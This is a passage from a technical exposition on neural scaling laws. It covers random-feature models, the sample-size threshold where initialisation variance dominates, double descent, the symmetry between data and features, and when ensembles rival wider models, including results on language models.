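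This argument holds P fixed while the width grows, so it doesn't rule out that C′ depends on P. The √N law requires C′ to stay roughly constant in P, as it does on the plateau of the noisy random-feature model. That model reproduces the √N law when its noise variance is 1/N, but so would any model with a constant variance of order 1/N and b = 2. The agreement is therefore weak evidence for the model's other assumptions, such as Gaussian noise.

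The constant in front of √N depends on the target. In the noisy model, the two parts of the error in an eigenfunction are equal at a sample size P* of about (κ/λ)√N, where λ is the eigenfunction's eigenvalue and κ is the effective ridge. With N = 1,000 and κ = 1, P* is about 30 for an eigenvalue of 1 and about 3,000 for an eigenvalue of 0.01.

Most targets mix many eigenfunctions. To test a simple mixture, Atanasov and colleagues trained networks of width 500 on the sum of a linear and a cubic polynomial of 25-dimensional inputs. In lazy networks, the error and the variance were both weighted sums of their values on the linear and cubic tasks alone, as the model predicts. A power-law target is a similar sum with more terms, and its infinite-width error usually falls more slowly than 1/P².

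The square root is therefore specific to the polynomial tasks. The same argument makes P* proportional to N if b = 1 and to N² if b = 0.5. The researchers stressed the dependence on b and expected N^(1/b) for realistic data, but they measured the exponent only on polynomials.

### The threshold without additive noise

In their 2024 paper, Atanasov and colleagues showed that a threshold can also appear without additive noise. In this version ψ = Az, with independent Gaussian entries in A, and the random draw of A alone makes the predictions vary. With no ridge, no label noise and P below the feature count K, the two parts of the error scale as

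error with infinitely many features ∝ P^(−a·min(β, 2)),

initialisation variance ∝ P^(−a·min(β, 1)) × P/(K − P),

where a is the capacity exponent and β is the source exponent. For easy targets (β above 1) and P much smaller than K, the variance is proportional to P^(1−a)/K. The two parts are then equal at

P* ∝ K^(1/(1 + a·min(β − 1, 1))).

In simulations with 10,000 fixed features and K = 1,000, initialisation variance did make up most of the error beyond a certain sample size.

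The two versions give different powers. For a = 1.5 and β = 2, with all constants equal to 1, they compare as follows:

| | Feature noise of variance 1/N | No additive noise |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite-width error | P⁻³ | P⁻³ |
| Initialisation variance | 1/N | 1/(K√P) |
| Threshold P* | N^(1/3) | K^0.4 |
| P* when N or K is 1,000 | 10 | 16 |
| P* when N or K is 1,000,000 | 100 | 251 |

The infinite-width error is the same with and without feature noise, so the difference comes from the variance. With noise, the variance stays near 1/N however large the dataset is. Without noise, the variance comes from random features mixing eigenfunctions the model has learned with weaker ones it has not. The model learns more eigenfunctions as the dataset grows, so this variance keeps falling, here as 1/√P. The infinite-width error needs more data to drop below a falling variance than below a constant one,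 which is why the power is 0.4 without noise instead of 1/3.

A network with two hidden layers of width N has roughly N² tangent-kernel features, so K^0.4 corresponds to N^0.8. At width 1,000, again with all constants equal to 1, the threshold would be 10 examples for feature noise and about 250 for random mixing.

The exponent of 0.4 applies when all the learner's features have the same typical strength. If their variances instead fall as j^(−2/3), where j ranks the features from strongest to weakest, the threshold grows only as K^0.25, because the weaker features add less.

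*Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression* (Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz, 2024) proves error rates that imply the same threshold when the features have equal strength. The proof assumes that certain sums over eigenfunctions stay close to their averages, which is not true for many nonlinear features. The error formula still agreed closely with the results of random-feature regression on 300 pictures of clothing.

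Their rates also give the number of features a model needs to match the infinite-feature learning curve. For a = 1.5 and β = 2 with exact labels, this number grows as P^2.5, which is about 100,000 features for 100 examples. Label noise reduces the requirement because it keeps the error so high that the smaller effect of a limited feature count hardly matters. With the best choice of ridge, the error then falls only as P^(−0.75), and about P^0.625 features are enough to achieve that rate. For 10,000 examples this is roughly 300 features, compared with ten billion when the labels are exact.

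### Hard tasks and real data

On hard tasks, where β is 1 or less, the noise-free version has no early threshold. The infinite-feature error and the variance then contain the same power of P, apart from the factor P/(K − P), so P* grows roughly in proportion to K. For the random target of Bahri and colleagues, the test error in large systems is

E₁ = E∞ / (1 − P/K).

Having only K random features raises the error by 11% at P = K/10, doubles it at P = K/2, and multiplies it by ten at P = 0.9K. The threshold is therefore K/2. With L successive layers of K random features each, the threshold falls to K/(L + 1), which is still proportional to K.

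Many real datasets resemble hard tasks, because the learning-curve exponents that Bahri and colleagues measured are typically below 1. For power-law targets in this range b = aβ, and a is greater than 1, so an exponent below 1 implies that β is below 1 as well. (Some of these exponents come from trained networks, which makes them only a rough guide to the infinite-width error of a kernel.)

With feature noise, the threshold P* scales as N^(1/b), so it grows faster than the width N when b < 1. If b = 0.5, quadrupling the width multiplies P* by 16. If b is below 0.5, N^(1/b) eventually exceeds the number of features K in a network with two hidden layers, which is roughly N². The shortage of features then matters before the noise does, at a sample size proportional to K.

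A slowly falling learning curve also blurs the threshold. If the variance is constant, its share of the error is r/(1 + r), where r = (P/P*)ᵇ:

| Sample size | Variance share, b = 2 | Variance share, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| P*/10 | 1% | 24% |
| P*/2 | 20% | 41% |
| P* | 50% | 50% |
| 2P* | 80% | 59% |
| 10P* | 99% | 76% |

The dataset must grow fourfold to raise finite width's share of the error from 20% to 80% when b = 2, and 256-fold when b = 0.5. On a hard task, where b is small, finite width can therefore cause a noticeable part of the error long before the dataset reaches P*, so P* alone is a poor guide to when a wider network would be worth having.

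Atanasov and colleagues also trained convolutional networks to tell four kinds of animal from four kinds of vehicle in photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. They used between 512 and 32,768 training examples. As in the polynomial experiments, very lazy networks entered the variance-dominated regime at smaller sample sizes than richer ones. In the rich networks, however, the variance eventually began to fall as the dataset grew, which a constant noise plateau does not predict. All the networks had the same width, so the experiment could not show how P* grows with N on images.

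### Double descent

P* is different from the double-descent peak at P = K, although both depend on model size and involve variance. At the peak, exactly one set of weights fits the training data perfectly, and these weights often have to be very large. With fewer examples, many sets of weights fit perfectly, and the regression can pick the smallest. With many more examples, no set of weights fits them all, and the discrepancies largely average out.

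Defilippis and colleagues found that the error at the peak grows as one over the square root of the ridge when the ridge is small, so a ridge 100 times smaller makes the peak ten times higher. The threshold remains even without the peak. In 2024, Atanasov and colleagues ran simulations with a ridge large enough to eliminate the peak, and initialisation variance still came to dominate the error.

In the polynomial experiments, the two sample sizes are far apart for all but the narrowest networks. At width 1,000, the peak would lie near a million examples, a hundred times the size of the largest dataset. At width 30, a network has about 1,200 weights, and the larger datasets contain more examples than that. Some random-feature models have another peak where P equals the width, and P* can also come before that peak.

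### Learning one polynomial degree at a time

Kernels and random-feature models also have a series of sample-size thresholds that depend on the input dimension d and exist even at infinite width. There are about d^q/q! independent polynomials of degree q in d variables. For unstructured inputs, such as random points on a sphere, a model needs about that many examples to learn the degree-q part of a target.

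Aguirre-López, Franz and Pastore (2025), in *Random features and polynomial rules*, calculated and simulated a learning curve that shows both these steps and the double-descent peak. Their model had 30-dimensional inputs and 10,000 random features, and its task was to predict the sign of a polynomial with equally strong linear and quadratic parts. The error fell when P reached about 30, as the model learned the linear part, and again near P = 450, as it learned the quadratic part. It then rose to a peak near P = 10,000, the number of features.

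The feature count limits the degree in a similar way. With about d^q features, the model can represent polynomials only up to degree q, however many examples it has. The smaller of P and K therefore determines the highest degree it can learn.

Adding data or features doesn't help if the activation function lacks the component needed to learn the target. ReLU's expansion in Hermite polynomials, the natural basis for Gaussian inputs, has no cubic term. On a purely cubic target, random ReLU features stayed at 50% error, no better than guessing. Features based on ELU, a smoother relative of ReLU with a nonzero cubic term, learned the target.

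The ten-dimensional sphere used in the polynomial experiments has 10, 54, 210 and 660 independent polynomials of degrees 1 to 4. An infinitely wide lazy network therefore needs several hundred examples before making much progress on a quartic target. Until then, nearly all of its error is bias, and a finite lazy network does almost as well. Initialisation variance can dominate only after the infinite-width error has fallen, so P* comes after the degree threshold. In a wide network, P* also comes long before the double-descent peak.

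## How the error depends on width

The threshold P* applies to a network of fixed width trained on a growing dataset. In practice, the dataset is often fixed and the model can be made larger. How much this reduces the error depends on whether the error is limited mainly by data or by model size.

### Scarce and plentiful resources

Bahri and colleagues found and named two patterns. In resolution-limited scaling, the error falls as the scarcer resource grows, with an exponent that depends on the data. In variance-limited scaling, the gap between the error and its floor shrinks as the plentiful resource grows, with an exponent of 1.

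The exponent for width is 1 because the variance of a wide network's predictions is of order 1/N. Similarly, as the dataset grows, a small network approaches the result it would reach with unlimited data, with a variance of order 1/P. The argument assumes nothing about the architecture or the data except that the limit is smooth.

To measure the width exponent, Bahri and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on 100 examples, at widths from 64 to 11,585, and averaged over 50 initialisations. The gap fell as 1/N across several datasets, activation functions and error measures. However, they measured the gap from each network's own linearisation, not from the exact infinite-width kernel. A network and its linearisation start with the same random kernel, so the subtraction removes much of the error that this randomness causes. The experiment therefore mainly tests how changes in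 the kernel during training affect the error.

For the data exponent, they trained networks with about 1,000 weights on much larger datasets and again found an exponent of 1.

The resolution-limited exponents came from larger image classifiers and varied between datasets. Merging the 100 classes of an image dataset into broader categories left the data exponent unchanged, but adding noise to the images changed it considerably. This suggests that the exponent depends more on the inputs than on the labels.

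Bahri and colleagues proposed a geometric explanation. If the inputs fill a d-dimensional region, the distance between neighbouring training examples shrinks as P^(−1/d). A model that is accurate to first order between neighbours makes errors proportional to the distance squared, so its squared error falls as P^(−4/d). With d = 8, the exponent is 0.5. Networks trained to imitate other networks on inputs with two to nine dimensions followed the 4/d rule closely. The relationship was less clear on real images, where the dimension has to be estimated.

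### Power-law data and random features

*A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) solves a model that contains both kinds of scaling. Each input consists of M independent Gaussian numbers, called latent features, and the variance of the kth feature falls as k⁻ᵃ. The learner is the noise-free model ψ = Az, which uses K random mixtures of the latent features and is trained on P examples. The target is random, as in the work of Bahri and colleagues.

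M must be much larger than both K and P, even though real inputs can have fewer dimensions than there are training examples. CIFAR-10, for example, has 50,000 small colour training images of only 3,072 numbers each, and a linear map cannot produce more than 3,072 independent features from them. But when Maloney and colleagues passed the images through random ReLU neurons, the power law in the feature variances extended further as they added neurons. The large latent space represents this effect of nonlinearity while keeping the model linear.

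Let m be the smaller of K and P, and n the larger. With no ridge and no label noise, the error is

E = m c / (1 − m/n),

where the cutoff c solves m = Σₖ λₖ/(λₖ + c). This is the earlier cutoff equation without the noise term. For a power-law spectrum c is proportional to m⁻ᵃ, which gives

E ∝ K^(1−a) / (1 − K/P) when K < P,

E ∝ P^(1−a) / (1 − P/K) when P < K.

Both kinds of scaling appear in each line. When features are scarce, the error contains the factor K^(1−a) and depends on P only through 1/(1 − K/P), which is about 1 + K/P when P is much larger than K. The same model is therefore resolution-limited in K and variance-limited in P. Atanasov and colleagues stressed in 2024 that these are not separate regimes, because every model has one resource scarcer than the other.

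For a = 1.5, doubling K when it is scarce divides the error by about 1.4, the square root of 2. When data are scarce instead, with P/K = 0.1, doubling K only lowers the penalty for limited features from 11% to about 5%, and no increase in K can remove more than that 11%. Beyond that point, only more data reduces the error, and halving it takes four times as many examples.

### The effect of a ridge

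The formula diverges at K = P, the double-descent peak. Maloney and colleagues found in simulations that with the best ridge the error instead closely follows (1/K + 1/P)^(a−1). Zhang (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws From Large-N Field Theory*, solved the model for any ridge and showed that this law is exact only in special cases. It holds when a = 2 and when either K or P is much smaller than the other. For a = 1.5 and K = P, the true error is about 9% higher than the law gives.

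Zhang's approximate formula gives the following errors for P = 1,000 and a = 1.5, as percentages of the target's variance:

| Feature count K | No ridge | Best ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16.0% | 15.7% |
| 500 | 12.9% | 8.6% |
| 1,000 | diverges | 7.0% |
| 2,000 | 9.1% | 6.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| unlimited | 4.6% | 4.6% |

The ridge matters most when K and P are similar. Without it, going from 500 to 1,000 features would greatly increase the error, whereas with the best ridge every increase in K reduces it. The final column also shows the two kinds of scaling merging gradually. At K = 1,000, neither data nor features are clearly the limiting resource, and adding either one reduces the error.

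If the strength of each feature stays fixed, the best ridge varies with scale roughly as (1/K + 1/P)^(a−2). It is the same at every scale for a = 2, but doubles for a = 1.5 when K and P both grow fourfold.

These power laws end as K approaches M, the number of latent features. With plentiful data, the error then drops below the power law, and without label noise it reaches zero at K = M. Maloney and colleagues suggested estimating M for natural text by fitting this drop in language models. The models available in 2022 did not show it.

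### The symmetry between data and features

Swapping K and P in the model leaves the error unchanged because examples and features play similar mathematical roles. Each example is a list of M random numbers, and each feature is a list of the M random weights with which it mixes the latent features. Training uses only the product of each example's list with each feature's list, and these products form a table with K rows and P columns. Exchanging examples and features transposes this table.

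The symmetry is exact for any ridge in the limit of large K, P and M. It holds even though the examples have power-law variances and the feature weights have equal variances, because Zhang's solution depends only on the product of their covariance matrices.

Measurements on language models do not show conclusively whether real networks share the symmetry. Maloney and colleagues noted that early measurements gave different exponents for data and parameters, while later ones, with longer training on more data, gave equal exponents. It is hard to confirm that the exponents are equal from the best division of a computing budget, because slightly unequal exponents lead to almost the same division.

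Label noise breaks the symmetry because it comes from the examples, not the features. Suppose a = 1.5, there is no ridge, and the noise has variance τ². With 100 features and 1,000 examples, fitting the noise adds 0.11τ² to the test error. With 1,000 features and 100 examples, it adds 0.61τ² because the model has enough features to fit every noisy label.

The symmetry also depends on the random target, which is a hard task. With K features and unlimited data, the fraction of eigenfunction φₖ that remains as error is c/(λₖ + c). With P examples and unlimited features, it is the square of this fraction, times a constant. If λₖ = 1 and c = 0.01, a shortage of features leaves about 1% of φₖ unlearned, and a shortage of data leaves only about 0.01%, apart from the constant. For a random target these differences cancel in the sum over eigenfunctions. For an easy target, which lies mostly in the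 leading eigenfunctions, they do not, and the exponents become

a × min(β, 1) for features and a × min(β, 2) for data.

With a = 1.5 and β = 2, ten times as many features reduce the error by a factor of 32, while ten times as much data reduces it by a factor of 1,000. On hard tasks, the exponents for features and data are equal.

### Rare features

Data can also be the less effective resource. In *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features*, Sous and Winer (2026) replaced the Gaussian latent features with ones that are zero in most examples, and kept the rest of the model. The k-th feature is nonzero with probability k^(−δ), and they chose its size when nonzero so that its variance is still k⁻ᵃ. Such a feature could represent a rare medical term that is very informative in the few documents where it occurs.

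A learner cannot learn anything about a latent feature that is zero in every training example. The k-th feature appears about P k^(−δ) times in P examples, so most features beyond k ≈ P^(1/δ) never appear. When δ > 1, the number of distinct features in the data grows more slowly than P. For δ = 2, a dataset of 10,000 examples contains only about 177 distinct latent features, and a dataset ten times as large contains about three times as many.

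The error is then the combined variance of the unseen features, and the exponents are

a − 1 for features and (a − 1)/δ for data.

In the main simulations, a was 3.3 and δ was 2, which gives exponents of 2.3 for the number of learned features and 1.15 for the amount of data. Learning ten times as many features therefore reduces the error by a factor of 200, while using ten times as much data reduces it by a factor of only 14. Under a fixed computing budget, the best dataset size grows as the square of the feature count. The double-descent peak moves from K = P to the point where K equals the number of latent features that have appeared in the data.

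Sous and Winer repeated the experiment with random ReLU features. The error fell with an exponent of about 1.5 as they added features and about 1.2 as they added data. Without sparsity, both exponents were about 1.5. The asymmetry therefore remained with ReLU features but was much smaller than in the linear model, mainly because the feature exponent dropped from 2.3 to 1.5.

The first layer stayed random in all these experiments. Zhang expected the symmetry to also fail in models that learn their features, because training adapts the features to the data but leaves the data unchanged.

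### When extra width helps more slowly

The variance-limited exponent of 1 holds only when the random features have similar strengths, so that each new feature contributes equally to the average. Atanasov and colleagues considered features whose variances fall as j^(−η), where j ranks them from strongest to weakest.

When data are scarce, the decay η determines the fraction by which the error exceeds its infinite-feature value:

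| Decay of feature strength η | Excess error with K features |
|---|---|
| below 1/2 | proportional to P/K |
| between 1/2 and 1 | proportional to (P/K)^((1−η)/η) |
| above 1 | approaches a constant as K grows |

For η = 0.75, the exponent is 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. Reducing the excess error tenfold then takes a thousand times as many features, instead of the ten times needed when all features are equally strong. A moderate decay in feature strength can therefore make widening the model very inefficient.

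For η above 1, a few strong features dominate the kernel, so it remains random even with infinitely many features. With η = 1.2, the error on a random target stays about 20% above the value for equally strong features. Simulations with 10 training examples and 10,000 latent features showed both the slower power laws and the constant excess.

Earlier experiments on networks that learn features had also found width exponents different from 1. Atanasov and colleagues pointed out that unequal feature strengths are only one possible cause. Training also creates correlations between the weights of different layers, which their calculation excludes.

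"Width" also means different things in these results. In a random-feature model, it is the number of features, K, and the correction is of order 1/K. A deep network with N neurons per layer has roughly N² tangent-kernel features, so its correction would be of order 1/N² if those features were independent. The measured correction is of order 1/N because the features share neurons, so the kernel's fluctuations average out as if there were only about N independent contributions.

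### Power laws across random layers

The resolution-limited exponent a − 1 depends on how fast the feature variances fall. The model can describe deep networks only if a power law in the inputs persists through their layers. Maloney and colleagues conjectured that better architectures preserve this power law better.

Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, proved that one random layer preserves the exponent when the inputs are Gaussian, a is greater than 1 and the activation function is a polynomial. If the polynomial has degree p, the k-th eigenvalue of the layer's output is of order

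(log^(p−1)(k + 1) / k)ᵃ

for almost all k up to the number of neurons. The logarithm comes from counting products. Squaring a neuron's input creates products of pairs of latent features, and the product of the i-th and j-th has a variance of order (ij)⁻ᵃ. The number of pairs with ij below some value X grows as X log X instead of X, so slightly more features have any given strength, and the eigenvalues fall slightly more slowly.

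The products are also how a nonlinear layer extends the power law. A list of v numbers has about v² pairwise products, so a quadratic layer can have many more independent features than its input has coordinates. This supports using a large latent space in the solvable model.

The logarithm does not change the exponent in the limit, but it has a large effect on measured exponents. For Gaussian inputs with a = 1.31, quadratic and cubic activations gave fitted exponents between 1.06 and 1.17 over the eigenvalues the researchers used. This difference is substantial because the error depends on a − 1. Doubling a scarce K would divide the error on a random target by 1.24 if a = 1.31, but by only 1.04 if a = 1.06. An exponent fitted to a limited range of eigenvalues is therefore a poor basis for predicting how much width helps.

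Paquette and colleagues also measured the eigenvalues at each layer of several networks on CIFAR-10. The images had a fitted exponent of 1.35. The eigenvalues at every layer approximately followed a power law, but each random fully connected layer lowered the exponent, while the exponents in a random residual network stayed between 1.13 and 1.34. After training, the last layers had exponents from 1.40 to 1.53, slightly steeper than the input. The power-law form thus also holds for ReLU networks and trained weights, which the theorem doesn't cover, but the exponent changes with depth and training.

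### The role of training time

The results so far describe fully trained models. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, solved a random-feature model during training by gradient descent. They found that early in training, the gap between a finite-width model and its infinite-width limit shrinks as one over the width. Late in training, it shrinks as a power of the width, with an exponent that depends on the task.

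A rough calculation for a random target and unlimited data shows why. After a training time t, gradient descent has learned the first t^(1/a) eigenfunctions, those with λₖt greater than about 1. With infinitely many features, the remaining error is proportional to t^(−(a−1)/a). If K is much larger than t^(1/a), the finite model has more than enough features for what it has learned, and the random errors in its kernel cause only a correction of order 1/K. Once t^(1/a) reaches K, the model runs out of features and its error levels off at a value proportional to K^(1−a).

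For a = 1.5, the error falls as t^(−1/3) until t is of order K^1.5, then levels off at a value proportional to K^(−1/2). A model with twice as many features can therefore benefit from 2.8 times as much training. If compute C is proportional to K × t, the error is lowest when K grows as C^0.4 and t as C^0.6. Training time grows faster than model size because the error falls more slowly with time than with features. These time exponents assume fixed features, and feature learning can improve them on hard tasks.

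The measurements of Bahri and colleagues are consistent with the early part of this account. Their networks had only 100 training examples and trained for at most 500 steps, so they were wide relative to the amount of data and training. Their exponent of 1 does not apply to a network that trains for a long time on a very large dataset, where width can become the bottleneck.

Training can also fail when data are sparse. Sous and Winer studied gradient descent with a fixed step size when rare latent features take larger values than common ones, which happens if δ > a. A single extreme example can then make the steps so large that the weights diverge. The probability of divergence falls with sample size P as P^(−(a−1)/(δ−a)). For a = 1.5 and δ = 2, this is 1/P, so a tenfold larger dataset makes failure ten times less likely. Smaller steps, or a limit on the size of each update, can restore stability.

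## What averaging over several networks removes

A wider network has less initialisation variance. So does an ensemble, a set of networks trained on the same data from different initialisations, whose outputs are averaged. An ensemble of J networks has the expected error

E_J = Ē + (E₁ − Ē)/J,

where E₁ and Ē are again the errors of one network and of an average over infinitely many. The networks deviate from this average independently of each other, so averaging divides only the initialisation variance, E₁ − Ē, by J.

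Ensembling can be used to measure initialisation variance, which equals (E₁ − E_J) × J/(J − 1), where E₁ is the error of one network and E_J is the error of an average of J networks. If one network has an error of 0.10 and an average of 20 has an error of 0.043, the initialisation variance is 0.06. An infinite ensemble would still have an error of 0.04.

Two networks per dataset are enough for a rough estimate of Ē, which is the average product of two different networks' errors on the same input. The networks' independent deviations cancel in this average, leaving only the error they share. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) use this fact in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*.

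### Averaging predictions, features or kernels

An ensemble usually averages its networks' predictions, but one can also average their final kernels, or the features derived from those kernels, and run a single regression on the average. Atanasov and colleagues compared these three methods on networks of width 100 trained on a linear target.

Averaging the kernels, features or predictions of several networks improved on a single network once the sample size P was near the threshold P*. In lazy networks, averaging kernels worked best and averaging features did nearly as well, while averaging predictions gave a much higher error. In rich networks, the three methods performed about equally. Averaging the kernels of rich networks gave the lowest error overall.

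The earlier single-feature example, with target z, feature z + ε and unlimited data, shows how such a gap can arise. Each model multiplies its feature by 1/(1 + σ²), so averaging J predictions gives

(z + ε̄)/(1 + σ²),

where ε̄ is the average noise, with variance σ²/J. The noise shrinks as J grows, but the prediction is still too small by a factor of 1 + σ². Averaging the features first gives the regression a cleaner feature, z + ε̄, so it chooses a weight closer to 1. The errors are:

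| | σ² = 0.1 | σ² = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.0909 | 0.00100 |
| Average of 20 predictions | 0.0124 | 0.0000509 |
| Regression on the average of 20 feature sets | 0.0050 | 0.0000500 |
| Average of infinitely many predictions | 0.0083 | 0.0000010 |
| Regression on the average of infinitely many feature sets | 0 | 0 |

Averaging 20 predictions leaves more than twice the error of averaging 20 feature sets when σ² = 0.1. When σ² = 0.001, the difference is only 2%, because each model hardly shrinks its prediction. This would explain why the two methods perform similarly in rich networks, if training makes the useful features stronger relative to the noise.

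The size of the gap in lazy networks is harder to explain. With 20 models, the shrinkage adds as much error as the remaining noise only if σ² is about 0.05. If the noise variance were exactly 1/N, it would be 0.01 at width 100, and averaging predictions would leave only 18% more error than averaging features. A much larger gap requires noisier features or another cause, such as limited data.

The shrinkage also means that ensembling can underestimate the error from feature noise. With σ² = 0.1, noise causes the whole error of 0.0909, but only 0.0826 of it is initialisation variance. The other 0.0083 is the same in every network, so it counts as bias.

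### Ensembling and widening

Averaging the kernels of J random-feature models, each with K features, gives the kernel of a single model with all JK features, up to a constant factor. Regression with the averaged kernel is therefore the same as one regression on all the features together, so averaging kernels widens the model.

Bordelon and colleagues used their 2024 model of training by gradient descent to show that averaging predictions over an ensemble reduces only the variance, whereas increasing model size also reduces bias. The fraction of each eigenfunction that remains unlearned on average depends on the number of features, so even an infinite ensemble of small models cannot match one infinitely large model. They offered this as an explanation for why ensembling on large datasets helped less than increasing model size in experiments by Vyas and colleagues (2023).

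*No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (Ruben, Tong and colleagues, 2024) gives an error formula for the bias that remains after averaging. With unlimited data, no ridge and no feature noise, a single model with cutoff c leaves, as before, a fraction c/(λₖ + c) of an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λₖ as error. An infinite ensemble leaves the square of this fraction. If the eigenvalue is 100 times the cutoff, the error drops from about 1% to 0.01%. If it is a hundredth of the cutoff, the error drops only from about 99% to 98%, because none of the models has learned much of that eigenfunction.

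For a random target with power-law eigenvalues, summing these errors shows that an infinite ensemble has 1/a times the error of a single model, where a is the capacity exponent. If a = 1.5, averaging infinitely many models removes only a third of the error, and a single model with 2.25 times as many features does as well. With this exponent, averaging two models reduces the error by 17%, while doubling the features of one model reduces it by 29%.

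### One large model or several small ones

Ruben and colleagues proved that when a fixed total number of random features is divided equally among J models and the ridge is tuned, the lowest achievable error increases with J, so a single large model is always best. This is because widening a model, while adjusting its ridge to keep the bias the same, reduces the variance faster than averaging more models does. The theorem applies to the large-system error formula, which treats the features as Gaussian mixtures of the kernel's eigenfunctions.

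Splitting a model into an ensemble can help when its regularisation is poor, as the earlier results for P = 1,000 and a = 1.5 show. With the best ridge, the error is 7.0% for a model with 1,000 features and 8.6% for one with 500. The error of an ensemble of two 500-feature models must fall between these values. Without a ridge, the 1,000-feature model is at the double-descent peak and its error diverges, while the ensemble's error is at most 12.9%.

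Ensembles come close to the best error when each member has many more features than there are examples. For a random target with no ridge, finite size raises the error above its infinite-feature value by a fraction

P/(JK − JP) for J models with K features each,

P/(JK − P) for one model with all JK features.

The two are nearly equal when K is much larger than P. For 1,000 examples and a total of 10,000 features, they give:

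| Number of models | Features in each | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 11% |
| 2 | 5,000 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 2,000 | 20% |
| 8 | 1,250 | 50% |

Ruben and colleagues saw the same pattern when they divided 1,024 random ReLU features among several models that classified CIFAR-10 images. Splitting the features always raised the lowest achievable error, but only slightly as long as each model had more features than examples. However, the ensembles performed well over a wider range of ridge values.

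*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) proves a related result without assuming Gaussian features. If every model has more features than examples and no ridge, an infinite ensemble makes exactly the same predictions as a single model with infinitely many features. A small ridge changes this only slightly. Disagreement between ensemble members therefore measures how much each member's predictions would change if it were infinitely wide. With realistic features, this can differ substantially from the uncertainty due to limited data, which ensemble disagreement is often used to measure.

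The theorem behind this equivalence assumes that a model's features are drawn independently. A lazy network's tangent-kernel features share neurons and are not independent draws, so the equivalence does not contradict the gap between averaging kernels and averaging predictions in these networks.

With fewer features than examples, the value of an ensemble depends on the task. Ruben and colleagues let the size of each model grow as the total feature count to a power ℓ, and used the remaining growth to add more models. The error then falls as the total feature count to the power of minus the smaller of

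aℓ × min(β, 2) for the bias and 1 − ℓ + aℓ × min(β, 1) for the variance,

where β is the source exponent. When ℓ = 1, all the growth goes into larger models. When ℓ = 1/2, the number of models and their size grow equally. For a = 1.5, a hundredfold increase in total features has the following effect:

| Task | Larger models only (ℓ = 1) | More and larger models (ℓ = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, β = 0.8 | error falls by a factor of 250 | error falls by a factor of 16 |
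| Easy, β = 2.4 | error falls by a factor of 1,000 | error falls by a factor of 320 |

On hard tasks most of the error is bias, so averaging over more models reduces the error only slightly. For a kernel of random ReLU features, Ruben and colleagues estimated β at about 0.08 for CIFAR-10 and 0.28 for handwritten digits, which makes both tasks hard. If these values are typical, ensembles of small random-feature models use features inefficiently on real data.

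### Language models trained on limited data

Ensembles of language models trained repeatedly on the same text have done better than this theory predicts. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on 200 million tokens (words or parts of words) of web text. They tuned the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the weight decay (a penalty on large weights, similar to a ridge). The best weight decay for their largest models was about 30 times the usual value.

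With this tuning, larger models always had a lower loss, the average negative log-probability they gave to the correct next token. Kim and colleagues fitted power laws to estimate the loss that each approach would reach with unlimited computing power:

| Approach | Estimated limiting loss |
|---|---|
| One ever-larger model | 3.43 |
| Ever more models of 300 million parameters | 3.34 |
| The same, with training settings chosen for the ensemble | 3.27 |
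| Ever more and ever-larger models | 3.17 |

An average of three 300-million-parameter models had a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model of any size, so the advantage of ensembles does not depend only on extrapolation.

Some of the results fit the random-feature theory. For an ensemble of J models, the gap between the loss and its limit shrank roughly as 1/J, but this is weak evidence because almost any average of independently trained models would do the same. It is more informative that ensembles of 150-million-parameter models had a worse limit than a single model of increasing size, as expected if small models have a bias that averaging cannot remove. The best ensemble members also trained for longer and with less weight decay than the best single model. This makes sense because averaging removes much of the variance that regularisation is meant to control, but not the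 bias that regularisation adds.

The no-free-lunch theorem implies that, with tuned regularisation, no ensemble can beat the infinite-size limit of a single model, but ensembles of 300-million-parameter language models did. The theorem does not strictly apply to them, since they minimise a different loss and weight decay is not exactly a ridge penalty. Ruben and colleagues argued that any violation in deep networks must come from feature learning, because lazy networks behave like kernel regression. That argument is less conclusive for language models, which also differ from the theory in their loss and optimiser.

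Yang and colleagues found a similar advantage in November 2026. They compared four models of 85 million parameters with one model twice as wide, which had about as many parameters as the four combined. After training on 100 million tokens with the same computing budget, the ensemble's loss was 0.16 lower. Across six model configurations, ensembles of four beat single models of the same total size by 0.12 to 0.20. Yang and colleagues used no weight decay, so their results conflict less directly with the theorem. But they scored each model at its best point during training, which limits overfitting in a similar way to weight decay.

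In the theory, training repeatedly on the same data can favour ensembles even when the features are random. When there are as many features as examples and no label noise, the variance from initialisation eventually grows as the square root of training time, while the error shared by all the models stays bounded. Averaging suppresses the growing part, so an ensemble can benefit from longer training. In the language models, the best number of passes through the data grew roughly as J^0.27, where J is the number of models, so it was about 45% higher for four models than for one. The theory predicts exponents of 0, 2/3 or 1 for very large ensembles, depending on the task, so it agrees with the language-model results only qualitatively.

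Kim and colleagues pointed to Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation, which is based on feature learning. It applies when several different features can each identify most examples, but the best predictions need all of them. A single network tends to learn only one of these features, while networks trained separately learn different ones. An ensemble therefore gains information that a larger network might fail to learn despite having enough capacity. In a random-feature model, by contrast, the features are fixed in advance and one regression can use them all.

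Another experiment by Kim and colleagues supports the idea that what the single models learned limited them more than their size did. They generated text with an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models and trained one new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of this text and the original data. The new model had a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best ordinary model of that size and 3.32 for the ensemble. It kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement with an eighth of the parameters.

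## Feature learning as alignment between kernel and task

The noisy random-feature model represents feature learning as a stronger signal along the target. Atanasov and colleagues based this on measurements of how training changes a network's final kernel.

### Measuring alignment

Kernel-task alignment is the share of a kernel's total strength that lies along the target function. To measure it, Atanasov and colleagues evaluated the final kernel between every pair of test inputs, which gives a matrix K, and put the correct outputs into a vector y. The alignment is

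yᵀKy / (|y|² Tr K),

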